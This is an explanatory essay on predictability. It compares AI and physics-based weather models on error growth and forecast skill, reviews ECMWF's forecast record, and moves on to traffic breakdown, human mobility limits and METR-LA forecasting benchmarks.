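Corrections learned from past cases appear to offer little help with today's weather. When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2%. The average correction strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. This probably fixes a real fault, since independent evidence suggests that ERA5 makes the circulation too weak. But nearly all the benefit came from corrections specific to the date. These changed quickly, and those for temperature and wind lost most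 of their resemblance to earlier ones within a day or two.

### Correcting the present or fitting the future

GraphCast's two starting maps contain roughly ten million numbers. With so many to adjust, tuning might produce starting maps that give an accurate forecast without being any closer to the true weather at that time. Vonich and Hakim compare this concern to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which changing a few pixels makes the classifier mistake one object for another.

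Their main check was to run the tuned states in Pangu-Weather, which has a different design. At four days, the tuned states reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and they made some Pangu-Weather forecasts worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two tuned maps, does not use vertical wind, and has a finer grid, so the maps had to be converted. The 21% may therefore understate the real improvement in the starting state. It may also overstate it, because both models learned from ERA5 and could share some of its errors. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, almost all of the improvement carried over to Pangu-Weather, and Vonich and Hakim concluded that model error mattered little. They no longer draw that conclusion after studying 732 cases.

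The researchers offer several other replies. Unlike adversarial attacks, which try to increase a network's error, the tuning reduces it. The corrections are about as large as the usual errors in weather maps, and they form patterns that make physical sense. In twelve cases the researchers replaced ERA5 with another reanalysis, MERRA-2, and got similar results. They also checked that the forecasts had not scored well simply by becoming blurred. Their best reply is that the error stops falling at a certain level, even after ten times as many rounds of tuning, so the method cannot make GraphCast reproduce any outcome at all. But none of these checks removes the basic difficulty that the researchers tuned the states using the same weather on which they later scored the forecasts. The MERRA-2 cases have the same problem, since the researchers tuned those states to MERRA-2's own later weather.

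The precision of the tuned states is another reason for caution. In a twin experiment, Vonich and Hakim found that small errors in GraphCast double about once a day. If a forecaster's starting state missed the tuned state by a thousandth of the tolerable error, the error would reach the tolerable limit after about ten doublings, so the forecast would last only about ten days. A 27-day forecast would need a starting error more than a hundred million times smaller than the tolerable error. When Vonich and Hakim tuned states over windows much longer than two weeks, the adjustments were so fine that they had to double the number of digits the computer used. So even for a model with no butterfly effect, no instrument could identify the starting state this exactly.

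### AI models without a butterfly effect

GraphCast can be used to study the limit only if errors grow in it as they do in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig tested this in six AI models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, which uses physical equations for large-scale flow and a neural network for the rest. They gave each model starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty.

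The experiments tested for six signs of the butterfly effect. Tiny errors should grow very fast at first, and do so where it is raining, at the smallest scales the model can represent, and mainly through winds that spread outwards. The resulting pattern should differ from the error pattern in ordinary forecasts, and the forecast horizon should level off as the starting error shrinks. ICON showed all six signs, even on coarse grids, but no AI model showed them all in a physically consistent way.

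Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed none of them. Small and large errors grew at the same moderate rate, as in the simple exponential law. If real weather behaved this way, one could forecast indefinitely far ahead by measuring the starting conditions ever more precisely. Selz and Craig had already found this pattern of error growth in Pangu-Weather in 2023.

GraphCast, FourCastNet, NeuralGCM and GenCast seemed to do better, but because of their hardware. Their tiny errors grew quickly, and GraphCast's horizon levelled off at about 15 days. These models run on graphics processors, which round numbers more coarsely to save time, and the rounding errors were larger than the tiny changes under test. The rounding errors also appeared all over the map instead of where it was raining. When the researchers moved FourCastNet and NeuralGCM to ordinary processors, the rapid growth disappeared. In GraphCast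 it shrank to about a fifth, and they could not run GenCast on ordinary processors.

The failure does not matter for everyday forecasts, because their starting errors are large enough to hide it. After about two days, errors grew at similar rates in all the models, including ICON. Selz and Craig suggest that small-scale errors might matter more in some rare situations, such as when a tropical cyclone moves into the middle latitudes.

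Larger models did no better, including Aurora, which has five times as many adjustable numbers as Pangu-Weather and was trained on forecasts and climate simulations as well as reconstructions of past weather. Selz and Craig attribute this to the training data. Even the best estimates of past weather contain errors about a thousand times larger than the changes in their test, so a network can learn from them how large errors grow but not how tiny ones do.

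Probabilistic AI models are trained to produce a realistic spread of outcomes. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each. In all four, the main differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over the following days, as they should. But the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of these differences at small scales. Three also failed to move energy from small scales to large ones in the expected way, although they had realistic amounts of energy at each scale.

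This is weaker evidence than the experiments with tiny errors. Chen and colleagues used a single date, the same one as Selz and Craig, and let each model create its own spread from random numbers. Selz and Craig had rejected that method because it reproduces the large uncertainty of ordinary forecasts. At scales of about 400 kilometres, three of the four models began with differences already as large as they could get, so there was no growth to observe. Only the probabilistic version of NeuralGCM began well below that level, and its differences did not grow as expected. Its grid is so coarse that it can barely represent weather at the 400-kilometre scale.

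### Skill from coarse data

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, but they blame missing detail instead of observational error. To test this, they trained networks on a simulated climate and on their toy atmosphere of slow and fast variables. Neither contains observational errors, yet networks trained on coarse data still lacked the butterfly effect. For the toy atmosphere, they trained twelve networks with the same design and scoring rule, changing only how much detail the data included. Tiny errors grew rapidly in the networks trained with full detail, much as they do in the toy atmosphere itself, but not in those trained on only the slow variables.

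Error growth rates explain why the networks with less detail forecast better. In the toy atmosphere's true equations, errors in the slow variables grow as fast as errors in the fast ones. In the network trained on coarse data, errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of that rate. A twin experiment with this network would therefore make the toy atmosphere seem far more predictable than it is.

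Attempts to predict weather backwards in time give further evidence that coarse data leave out part of the physics. Friction and similar processes erase small differences as time goes forward, so in reverse the same equations magnify them very quickly, and physics-based models break down almost at once. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network on ERA5 to predict earlier weather from later weather. It had useful skill for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for a matching network that predicted the future. The backward network had evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one in which less information is lost.

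The same explanation may account for a failed prediction about inference. Researchers once argued that forecasting from past data alone would require an archive with a near-identical match for today's weather, and one estimate put the necessary archive at 10³⁰ years. AI models make forecasts using about 40 years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the old estimates assumed error growth that is absent from coarse data. They also note that a neural network generalizes between similar situations, including those in different parts of the world, so it does not need a close match.

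Hassanzadeh and colleagues also tested whether a working weather model behaves like the toy networks. They used Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours, and ran each on its own. Useful skill lasted 9.3 days with the 24-hour network and only 2.0 days with the 1-hour one. Tiny errors grew at a constant moderate rate in the 24-hour network but grew fast in the 1-hour network, first at the smallest scales and then at larger ones. They do not claim that this fast growth is the real butterfly effect. It was not always strongest where it was raining, and the 1-hour network produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

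The drop in skill may have a simpler cause. A ten-day forecast takes 10 steps with the 24-hour network and 240 with the 1-hour network, and every step adds some error. Pangu-Weather's developers intended the shorter steps only for filling in the hours between the longer ones. Kieu found that a much simpler network also forecast better when it jumped directly to the target time than when it took many small steps. The toy atmosphere is therefore better evidence for the coarse-data explanation, because there the researchers could keep the time step fixed and change only whether the data included the fast variables.

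### Two readings and a test

Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors limited prediction to two weeks, no starting state should produce a skilful forecast of the real atmosphere beyond that. They found such states throughout 2020, so they suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. If so, AI models don't need to reproduce the butterfly effect, because it matters little for the weather they predict. Selz and Craig cite this as an alternative view, but consider conventional models more reliable on this question.

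The existence of a good starting state is weaker evidence than it seems. Lorenz's cap does not apply to a perfect model with no initial error. GraphCast is imperfect and does not represent thunderstorms, but its sensitivity to the starting state could make up for that. When a real storm changes the large-scale flow in the second week, some much smaller change to the starting state may have nearly the same effect on GraphCast's forecast. A method that uses the observed outcome can search for that change. The resulting forecast would follow the real weather for a month, even if nobody could have predicted the storm.

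The case for the short limit also comes from models, which is a point in favour of Vonich and Hakim. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that physics-based models have known faults, and that an AI model is not wrong merely because it disagrees with them. Still, the short limit has better support at present. Physics-based models with very different grids agree on it. The toy atmosphere shows that a network can forecast well and still be badly wrong about how errors grow, and most of the improvement from tuning did not carry over to a second model.

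Records of past forecasts cannot yet show which reading is right, because the two predict nearly the same thing when starting errors are as large as today's. Their predictions diverge only when the errors fall to about a tenth of that size. If weather services ever reduce errors that much, further reductions should keep extending the forecast horizon under one reading and extend it less and less under the other.

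An experiment with ICON could give an answer sooner. Researchers would start two runs from states that differ by a thousandth of today's uncertainty and continue them for a month, by which time they would have nothing in common. They would then tune GraphCast's starting state to follow the first run, and separately to follow the second. In ICON, the small scales are known to limit prediction to about two weeks. If the tuning still produced a month of useful skill for both runs, the method can succeed even where the limit is real, and its success with the weather of 2020 would not be evidence about the atmosphere's limit. If the skill ran out after about two weeks in both runs, the month of skill in the real atmosphere would be strong evidence that the true limit is longer than ICON's.

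GraphCast would first have to learn from ICON's output instead of ERA5, because otherwise a failure might only mean that it imitates ICON badly. The 20-kilometre version of ICON would be enough, since Selz and Craig have already run it for 45 days from starting differences this small. Another test, suggested by Vonich and Hakim, is to start a physics-based model from the tuned states. If its forecasts of the real weather stayed useful for much longer than two weeks, the quirks of one neural network could no longer explain the result. Otherwise the question would remain open, because the tuned states might work only in GraphCast.

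## The record of operational weather forecasts

ECMWF has issued global forecasts since August 1979 and has comparable scores from 1981 onward. The scores show how far the practical horizon has moved and, less clearly, why.

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts for 3 to 10 days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (ThatsMaths, 2020) gives the same rate over a longer period, and says a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980.

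Progress looks slower near the ground. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that the error in five-day forecasts of temperature at a height of about 1.5 kilometres has fallen by 40% since 1985. For temperature two metres above the ground, the error has fallen by 25% in 30 years.

### Has the pace held?

The one-day-per-decade rule is still in use, but the evidence people cite for it is getting old. A paper on seasonal forecasting by O'Reilly and others repeats the rule, citing Bauer and colleagues. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) track the lead time at which the anomaly correlation for the 500-hectopascal height drops below 0.8, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.6. That lead time has stayed high, but they see no clear sign of recent improvement. They think this is partly because the weather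 is easier to predict in some years than in others, and partly because the measure uses a single forecast, while ensembles have improved more.

The performance of ECMWF's forecasts has levelled off before. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) describes a flat period in the Northern Hemisphere that began at the end of 2009 and lasted over three years, although every upgrade in that period had improved the forecasts in testing.

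ECMWF distinguishes better forecasting from easier weather by comparing its current forecasts with those from the fixed system behind ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather. Any improvement in the fixed system's forecasts must come from easier weather or better observations, so if the current system's lead grows, the main cause must be a better model or better methods. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that 2025 brought the largest improvement by this measure in over a decade, thanks to an upgrade at the end of 2024.

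The ensemble has also kept improving. ECMWF scores it with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as the chance that the temperature will exceed 10 degrees or 11 degrees. ECMWF counts a temperature forecast for Europe as useful until its skill on this score drops below 25%. After an upgrade in 2023, forecasts remained useful more than 10 days ahead for the first time.

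One day per decade is therefore a fair summary of the years up to 2015. Since then, the rate has depended on the measure, and single forecasts of the large-scale flow may well have gained less. ECMWF's own goal required much faster progress. *Evaluating Performance and Improvements of the ECMWF Integrated Forecasting System* puts average skill at about one week and sets a goal of predicting high-impact weather up to two weeks ahead by 2025. At one day per decade, that improvement would have taken until late this century.

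### Observations and the methods that use them

The direct way to measure how much a type of observation improves forecasts is a data-denial experiment, in which researchers rerun past forecasts without that data and measure how much worse the forecasts get. But the result depends on the method used to feed observations into the model, as the history of weather satellites shows.

Satellites measure radiation from many layers of the atmosphere at once, and forecasters must infer air temperature from it. Many different temperature profiles could produce the same reading. Early methods used long-run averages to help choose among them, and errors from those averages ended up in the forecasts. ECMWF (2025), in a history of its first fifty years, says that at most forecasting centres these satellite profiles had "at best a neutral impact".

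In the 1990s ECMWF switched to variational methods, which look for the state of the atmosphere that best fits both the previous forecast and all the new readings. In simplified form, they find the state *x* that minimizes

J(x) = (x − b)² ÷ σ_b² + Σ (y_i − h_i(x))² ÷ σ_i²

Here *b* is the previous forecast, *y_i* is a reading, and *h_i*(*x*) is what that instrument should have read if *x* were true. Each σ is a typical error, so less reliable sources count for less. Suppose the previous forecast is 10 degrees with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 13 with a typical error of 2. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate is 10.6 degrees with a typical error of 0.89, so even the less reliable thermometer reduces the error by about a tenth.

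With this method, forecasters calculate what radiation the satellite would have measured for a given state of the atmosphere and compare that with the actual reading, so they no longer have to convert the radiation into a temperature profile first. In 1997 ECMWF introduced a version called 4D-Var, which runs the model forward through a window of several hours and compares it with each reading at the time the instrument took it. 4D-Var also keeps the estimated state consistent with the model's physics.

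Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere caught up with those for the Northern after 1999. Bauer and colleagues call this a breakthrough in *exploiting* satellite data through variational methods. Large amounts of satellite data had existed since the 1980s, so much of the gain came from better inference rather than more observations. This inference also took a lot of computation. In 2015, ECMWF's method ran the model about 100 times over each 12-hour window to produce one estimate of the current weather.

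In November 2024, 4D-Var began using the temperatures that weather stations report from two metres above the ground. Haiden and colleagues describe the upgrade, which also included a better land-surface model and other changes. In the northern winter, it improved the ensemble's temperature score by 11% one day ahead but only 2% ten days ahead. For wind speed, which benefited from other parts of the upgrade, the gains were 12% and 6%.

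Better observations in some places could still improve forecasts. A six-day forecast for Europe on 15 February 2014 had large errors, which Bauer and colleagues traced to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast while nudging the weather in that region towards what had actually happened, the error over Europe fell by about half. No forecaster could have done this at the time, and this is a single case chosen because the forecast was poor. But it suggests that some errors a week ahead come from known gaps in the observations.

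### Finer grids, ensembles and computing power

ECMWF's grid spacing has halved roughly every eight years, from about 200 kilometres in the early 1980s to 9 kilometres today. Each halving quadruples the number of grid columns and usually requires time steps half as long, so it takes about eight times as much computation. Upgrading the ensemble from 18 to 9 kilometres improved scores outside the tropics by 1 to 3% for the upper air and 2 to 6% near the surface. Haiden and colleagues find that ECMWF's experimental 4.4-kilometre model has errors in surface temperature and wind a few percent smaller than those of the 9-kilometre model.

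Forecasts can improve without a finer grid if the model better represents processes smaller than a grid box. According to ECMWF's history, a revised treatment of convection, the rising air that forms showers and thunderstorms, led to a breakthrough between 2006 and 2008 in predicting slow-moving tropical weather.

Ensembles, which ECMWF and its American counterpart introduced in 1992, also helped. With an ensemble, users can judge how much to trust a forecast, and it can show a danger that a single forecast would miss, although it doesn't make any single forecast more accurate. Nine and a half days before Hurricane Sandy reached New Jersey in 2012, and two days before the storm formed, ECMWF's ensemble gave a significant probability of a severe windstorm in the north-eastern United States.

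Most of these advances needed more computing power. Bauer and colleagues write that computing power had grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s, or a hundredfold per decade. Useful forecasts lengthened by one day per decade, so each extra day came with about a hundred times more computing. Observations and methods also improved over the same period, so this ratio doesn't measure how much computing an extra day requires, but it does show how much the inputs had to grow to sustain a steady gain.

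*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that ten times as much computing power improves temperature forecasts three days ahead by a third of a degree. At that rate, a one-degree improvement takes a thousand times as much computing power, and a two-degree improvement takes a million times as much. The estimate comes from historical data, in which computing power rose along with nearly everything else that helps a forecast, so some of the improvement attributed to computing may have had other causes.

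This pattern resembles the exponential law of error growth. It also means progress could slow simply because computers stop getting cheaper. In 2015 Bauer and colleagues expected future global models, with grid boxes at most a few kilometres wide, to need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as the models of the time and about ten times as much electricity.

### Training an AI weather model

Since 2025 ECMWF has also issued forecasts from a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Its physics-based model is called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). AI weather models like AIFS learn from a reanalysis, usually about 40 years of ERA5, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain:

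1. Researchers cut the archive into pairs of weather maps a fixed time apart, typically 6 to 24 hours. Forty years contain about 58,000 six-hour steps.
2. The network receives the earlier map of each pair and predicts the later one.
3. A formula scores the prediction, often by its mean squared error.
4. The computer works out how each adjustable number in the network affected the error and changes all of them slightly to reduce it.
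5. After many passes through the archive, the adjustable numbers are fixed and the network is ready to forecast.

ECMWF trains AIFS in a second stage on the starting states it uses for its daily forecasts, because these differ somewhat from ERA5. The network starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather and then uses each prediction as the input for the next, as GraphCast does. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps. Training requires a lot of computing power, but running the finished network requires far less than running a physics-based model.

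The network avoids solving the equations of motion but still depends on physics-based models. ERA5 comes from one, and Haiden and colleagues note that the AI models ECMWF runs start from the IFS's estimate of the current weather. Switching off that physics-based system would therefore stop these AI forecasts too.

AIFS showed this dependence soon after it went into operation. Slides from ECMWF (2026) describe "rain pox", blobs of false rainfall that appeared in its forecasts far from any real weather system. One cause was an upgrade to the IFS that changed the soil moisture in the starting states, so the network received inputs unlike those it was trained on.

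### How much further the AI models see

ECMWF reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% smaller than the IFS's for most variables in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The table shows some of these comparisons.

| Forecast | Comparison with physics-based model | Advantage of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-air weather, north of the tropics | Single forecasts | About a third of a day | Haiden and colleagues |
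| Temperature 1.5 km up, five days ahead | Single forecasts | Error 10% smaller | Haiden |
| Temperature 1.5 km up | Ensembles | Error up to 10% smaller | Haiden |
| Temperature 2 m up, at weather stations | Ensembles | Error up to 15% smaller | Haiden |
| Rain and snow | AIFS and IFS | Up to one day | ECMWF |

At a rate of one day per decade, a gain of a third of a day equals a little over three years of progress. The 10% cut in the five-day temperature error equals about eight years of progress at the average pace since 1985. The IFS also leads the physics-based models of other weather services by about a third of a day.

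Part of the advantage in single forecasts may come from blurring, because a network trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting something close to the average of the possible outcomes. Haiden and colleagues find that the anomaly correlations of AIFS and GraphCast fall between those of the IFS's single forecast and the smoother average of its ensemble. But blurring cannot explain the whole advantage, because AIFS also scores better when ECMWF compares full ensembles, using a score that penalizes forecasts with too narrow a range of outcomes.

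GraphCast has almost the same skill as AIFS for the upper air, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite GenCast, Google DeepMind's probabilistic model, among those that outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. But an AI model can lose its lead if nobody retrains it. Haiden and colleagues find that the gap tends to shrink as the physics-based model improves, and the IFS has already slightly overtaken Pangu-Weather.

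On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced its AI ensemble with a second version and made a major upgrade to the IFS. It trained the new version with a score that compares forecasts at several spatial scales, and limited the output to keep it physically consistent. The comparisons in the table are from before both changes.

### Extremes outside the archive

AIFS predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better than the physics-based IFS but tends to make the storms too weak. Similarly, two days before Storm Éowyn struck Ireland in January 2025, AIFS placed the strongest winds more accurately than the IFS, but according to ECMWF slides it forecast a peak wind of 33 metres per second, compared with 46 for the IFS.

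Training on squared error can make a model forecast storms that are too weak. Suppose one of two towns, each equally likely, will get a wind of 40 metres per second and the other will get 20. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 30 for both towns, which neither will get. A coarse grid can also weaken the forecast storm, and AIFS uses boxes of about 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the IFS. Haiden finds that AIFS is also worse than the IFS at predicting temperature in mountainous areas, where a coarse grid loses much of the terrain.

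Events more extreme than anything in the archive are a further problem for AI models. Zhongwei Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models do. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite this paper, along with work by Sun and colleagues (2025) on tropical cyclones outside the range of the training data, as evidence that AI models cannot forecast unprecedented extremes. A physics-based model has its own faults in such cases, but its equations for the movement of air and heat still apply when a storm breaks a record, whereas a network has no examples of such a storm to learn from.

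However, networks can generalize from one region to another, so an event with no precedent in one place can still resemble events elsewhere in the network's training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a study of the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which had no local precedent. Networks have the most difficulty with events that have no close parallel anywhere in the archive.

Average scores therefore overstate the benefit of switching to AI for a user who mainly needs disaster warnings. An AI model can forecast ordinary weather a third of a day further ahead than the model it replaces and still do worse at forecasting disasters.

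### What better inference has added

AIFS and the IFS start from the same estimate of the current weather, so the advantage of AIFS comes from better use of the archive, not from better measurements of today's atmosphere. The developers of the physics-based IFS had access to that archive too. The IFS was evidently not yet using all the information in its starting state to predict the following days, even when its score for the large-scale flow seemed to have levelled off.

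AI models have gained hours in forecasting the large-scale flow and at most a day in forecasting rain. They could not have done this without the physics-based system that supplies their training data and starting states. Variational methods probably achieved more, since satellite readings had been almost useless to most forecasting centres before these methods made them valuable. In both cases the information was already in the data, but extracting it took a better method and a lot of computation. Such gains become harder to find as methods improve, although nobody knows how much information remains unused.

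In at least one case, better inference has also helped more at short lead times. The 2024 upgrade made good use of existing thermometer readings, but most of its benefit to temperature forecasts had disappeared by day ten. A forecaster could keep improving tomorrow's forecast in this way without being able to predict much further ahead.

### Why the trend cannot show where it will end

A steady rise in the forecast horizon is weak evidence of how close forecasts are to a limit. Suppose the horizon for some type of forecast was 6 days in 1980 and 10 days in 2020. It may have followed a straight line, gaining one day per decade. Or there may be a limit of 15 days, with each decade closing about 14% of the remaining gap. The second path gives 7.2 days in 1990, 8.3 in 2000 and 9.2 in 2010, never more than 0.3 days from the straight line. A flat stretch of three years, like the one after 2009,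 could hide a difference that small. By 2060, however, the straight line reaches 14 days and the other path 12.2.

The trend is even harder to extend because it depends on inputs such as computing power. If computing power had grown tenfold per decade instead of a hundredfold, forecast scores would probably have risen more slowly, even though the atmosphere was no less predictable. Someone looking only at the scores might then have concluded that the limit was near.

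A plateau in forecast skill would be ambiguous too. David Burridge, who directed ECMWF from 1991 to 2004, recalls in the centre's history that improvements had become small by the late 1980s and that some council members had begun to question the research programme. That programme included the work on variational methods, which later brought major improvements.

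## Traffic forecasts on the road and in benchmarks

Road traffic repeats itself much more than the weather does. People drive to work and back at about the same times each day, so a stretch of motorway carries roughly as many cars this Tuesday morning as it did last Tuesday. Brilon and Geistefeldt (2007), in *A Stochastic Approach for Freeway Performance Estimation*, simulated a year of motorway traffic. They spread each day's traffic over the hours in the usual pattern for that weekday, then added random variation in demand and in the road's capacity, along with random rain, accidents and breakdowns.

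They applied the method to 105 kilometres of the A3 motorway near Frankfurt. Sections with fewer than about 15,000 vehicles per lane per day had little congestion, and accidents caused most of it. On busier sections congestion rose sharply, to as much as 300 hours a year. How predictable congestion is therefore depends partly on how busy the road is, because a queue caused by too many commuters arriving at once will probably form again tomorrow, while an accident today is little help in predicting where tomorrow's will be.

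### Jams without an obstacle

Some traffic jams form without an accident or a bottleneck. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama, a physicist at Nagoya University, and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres long and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 kilometres per hour. Traffic flowed freely at first, according to *An accident?* (2008), a press release from the Institute of Physics. But drivers always vary their speed a little to keep their distance, and on a crowded track even light braking makes the next driver brake too. The braking built up until some cars briefly stood still. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that the jam took roughly ten minutes to appear.

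Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, repeated the experiment on a 314-metre circuit inside a baseball stadium. They varied the number of cars from 10 to 40 and tracked them with a laser scanner. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, and jams began to appear with 28. With 28 to 30 cars, both free and jammed traffic occurred at the same density. On the second day, they ran two sessions with 30 cars, and cars in the jam stopped or nearly stopped in one session but not in the other.

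To predict a jam, a forecaster would have needed to know how people were driving as well as how many cars were on the circuit. On the first day the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not become more uneven as the circuit filled up, even with 40 cars.

A jam becomes easier to predict once it exists. On the circuit, the cluster of stopped cars moved backwards at about 20 kilometres per hour, which is also typical of jams on real expressways. At that speed, a forecaster who can see a jam five kilometres down the road has 15 minutes' warning, even without knowing why it formed.

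### When a busy motorway breaks down

Some traffic engineers believe that jams on real roads always start at a bottleneck. Even at a known bottleneck, though, nobody can say exactly how much traffic will cause one. Wu and Geistefeldt (2014), in *Modeling Reliability in Freeway Networks*, treat the volume at which traffic breaks down as random, because it varies even when external conditions stay the same. They describe it with a formula that engineers also use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

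chance of breakdown = 1 − e^(−(q/β)^α)

Here *q* is the volume in vehicles per hour, β sets the typical volume at which traffic breaks down, and α sets how much that volume varies. In an example for a German motorway with three lanes in each direction, β is 7,170 and α is 13. The table uses these values for five-minute intervals. Its last column treats the twelve intervals in an hour as independent, as Wu and Geistefeldt do.

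| Vehicles per hour | Chance of breakdown in five minutes | Chance within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 5,500 | 3% | 32% |
| 6,000 | 9% | 69% |
| 7,000 | 52% | Nearly 100% |

At 7,000 vehicles per hour, a jam within the hour is easy to predict. At 6,000, a forecaster who knows only the volume can do no better than give a 69% chance of one. Most of the uncertainty therefore falls in a fairly narrow range of volumes, which busy roads pass through twice a day. Longer routes have more places where traffic can break down. Wu and Geistefeldt estimate that doubling the length of a stretch lowers the volume it can carry at the same risk by about 6%.

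The breakdown looks random only because the detectors miss some of what causes it. Wu and Geistefeldt attribute the variation to driver behaviour combined with local conditions, so someone who could see the gap between every pair of cars might predict the breakdown more precisely. Road operators may also be able to reduce the variation, since Brilon and Geistefeldt found that the volume at which traffic broke down varied less on sections with variable speed limits.

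### The 93% ceiling on predicting people

Researchers have also looked for a limit by studying the people who make the trips. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, credits Chaoming Song and colleagues with the first method for calculating how predictable a person's movements could be. In 2010 they used three months of phone records from 45,000 people. Each time someone made a call, the records showed the nearest phone tower, which covers about three square kilometres on average. The typical user had no recorded location for about 70% of the hours, so the researchers estimated what the complete records would have shown.

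The first step is to calculate the entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a person's next location is to someone who knows all the earlier ones. The method comes from data compression. Starting at each hour in the record, one counts how many hours one must read before the sequence of places becomes one that has not occurred earlier. If the average count is Λ and the record contains *n* hours, then

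S ≈ log₂(n) ÷ Λ

People with fixed routines repeat long sequences, so their Λ is large and their entropy is low. Over three months, or about 2,200 hours, an average count of 14 hours gives an entropy of 0.8 bits, the most common value among the phone users. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between 1.74 equally likely places.

A theorem called Fano's inequality turns the entropy into a ceiling. Suppose the best possible forecaster names the right place with probability Π, out of *N* places. To find out where the person really is, one must first learn whether the forecast was right. That takes *H*(Π) bits on average, where *H*(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). If the forecast was wrong, one must also learn which of the other *N* − 1 places is correct, which takes at most log₂(*N* − 1) bits. The entropy cannot be larger than the total:

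S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

The right-hand side shrinks as the forecaster gets better, so Π cannot rise beyond the point where the two sides are equal. For a person with 64 possible places and an entropy of 0.8 bits, that limit is about 93%. Song and colleagues found that nearly everyone's limit was close to 93%, including people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres. A forecaster who named the place where the person was most often found at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time.

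The ceiling depends heavily on the size of the places and the length of the time step. For example, a person is almost certain to be in the same city five minutes from now. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, measured this effect using phone location data from 604 participants in a study of students in Copenhagen. With one-hour steps and squares 1.7 kilometres wide, similar to the scales in the original study, they found a ceiling of 95.5%. But always guessing that the person would stay put was right 88.3% of the time. The best possible forecaster's skill relative to this "no change" baseline is only 1 − 4.5/11.7, or about 0.62.

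When Ikanovic and Mollgaard ignored how long people stayed in one place and considered only where they went next, the ceiling fell to 71.1%. A simple model that predicted the person's most frequent next stop from their current place was right 39.8% of the time. The 71.1% ceiling doesn't cover predicting when the person will leave, which a traffic forecaster needs to know at least as much as the destination.

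Evidence conflicts on how close real methods come to these ceilings. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 88% for half a million phone users in Côte d'Ivoire. Simple models based on each person's recent locations were right 87% of the time for one class of travel histories and 95% for another. But *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) cites a predictor that used both time and location and was right only about half the time on another dataset. The tasks differed, so the gap may have little to do with the quality of the methods.

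The 93% limit also applies only to forecasts based on past locations, so a forecaster who had read the person's calendar could exceed it. The calculation looks only one step ahead, so it does not establish how far ahead movement can be predicted. It does show that much of human movement is regular enough to forecast, which fits with the success of the weekly average as a traffic forecast. Traffic also combines thousands of trips, so individual departures from routine partly cancel out.

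### Errors an hour ahead

Researchers compare traffic models on shared sets of past readings from road detectors. One widely used set, METR-LA, contains speeds recorded every five minutes by 207 highway detectors in Los Angeles County from March to June 2012, according to *GAS-PFN* (2026), a paper on a forecasting model. Models usually receive the last hour of readings and predict the next hour. Researchers train them on the first 70% of the period, tune them on the next 10% and test them on the last 20%, about 24 days.

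Many of the leading models are graph networks, which link each detector to its neighbours and combine their readings. A slowdown further along the road can then lower the speed forecast near a detector. *ST-GFM* (2026) presents one such model and lists average absolute errors for it and its rivals, presumably in miles per hour, since the detectors are in Los Angeles. In the table, DCRNN is the diffusion convolutional recurrent neural network of 2017, and the historical average is each detector's mean speed at the same time of the week in the training data.

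| Forecast for METR-LA | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.56 | 4.15 | 5.15 |
| Historical average | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| DCRNN (2017) | 2.77 | 3.15 | 3.60 |
| Graph WaveNet (2019) | 2.69 | 3.07 | 3.53 |
| STAEformer, as published | 2.65 | 2.97 | 3.34 |
| STAEformer, retrained for *ST-GFM* | 2.55 | 2.86 | 3.21 |
| T-Graphormer | 2.62 | 2.90 | 3.19 |
| TITAN | 2.41 | 2.72 | 3.08 |
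| ST-GFM (2026) | 2.55 | 2.80 | 3.10 |

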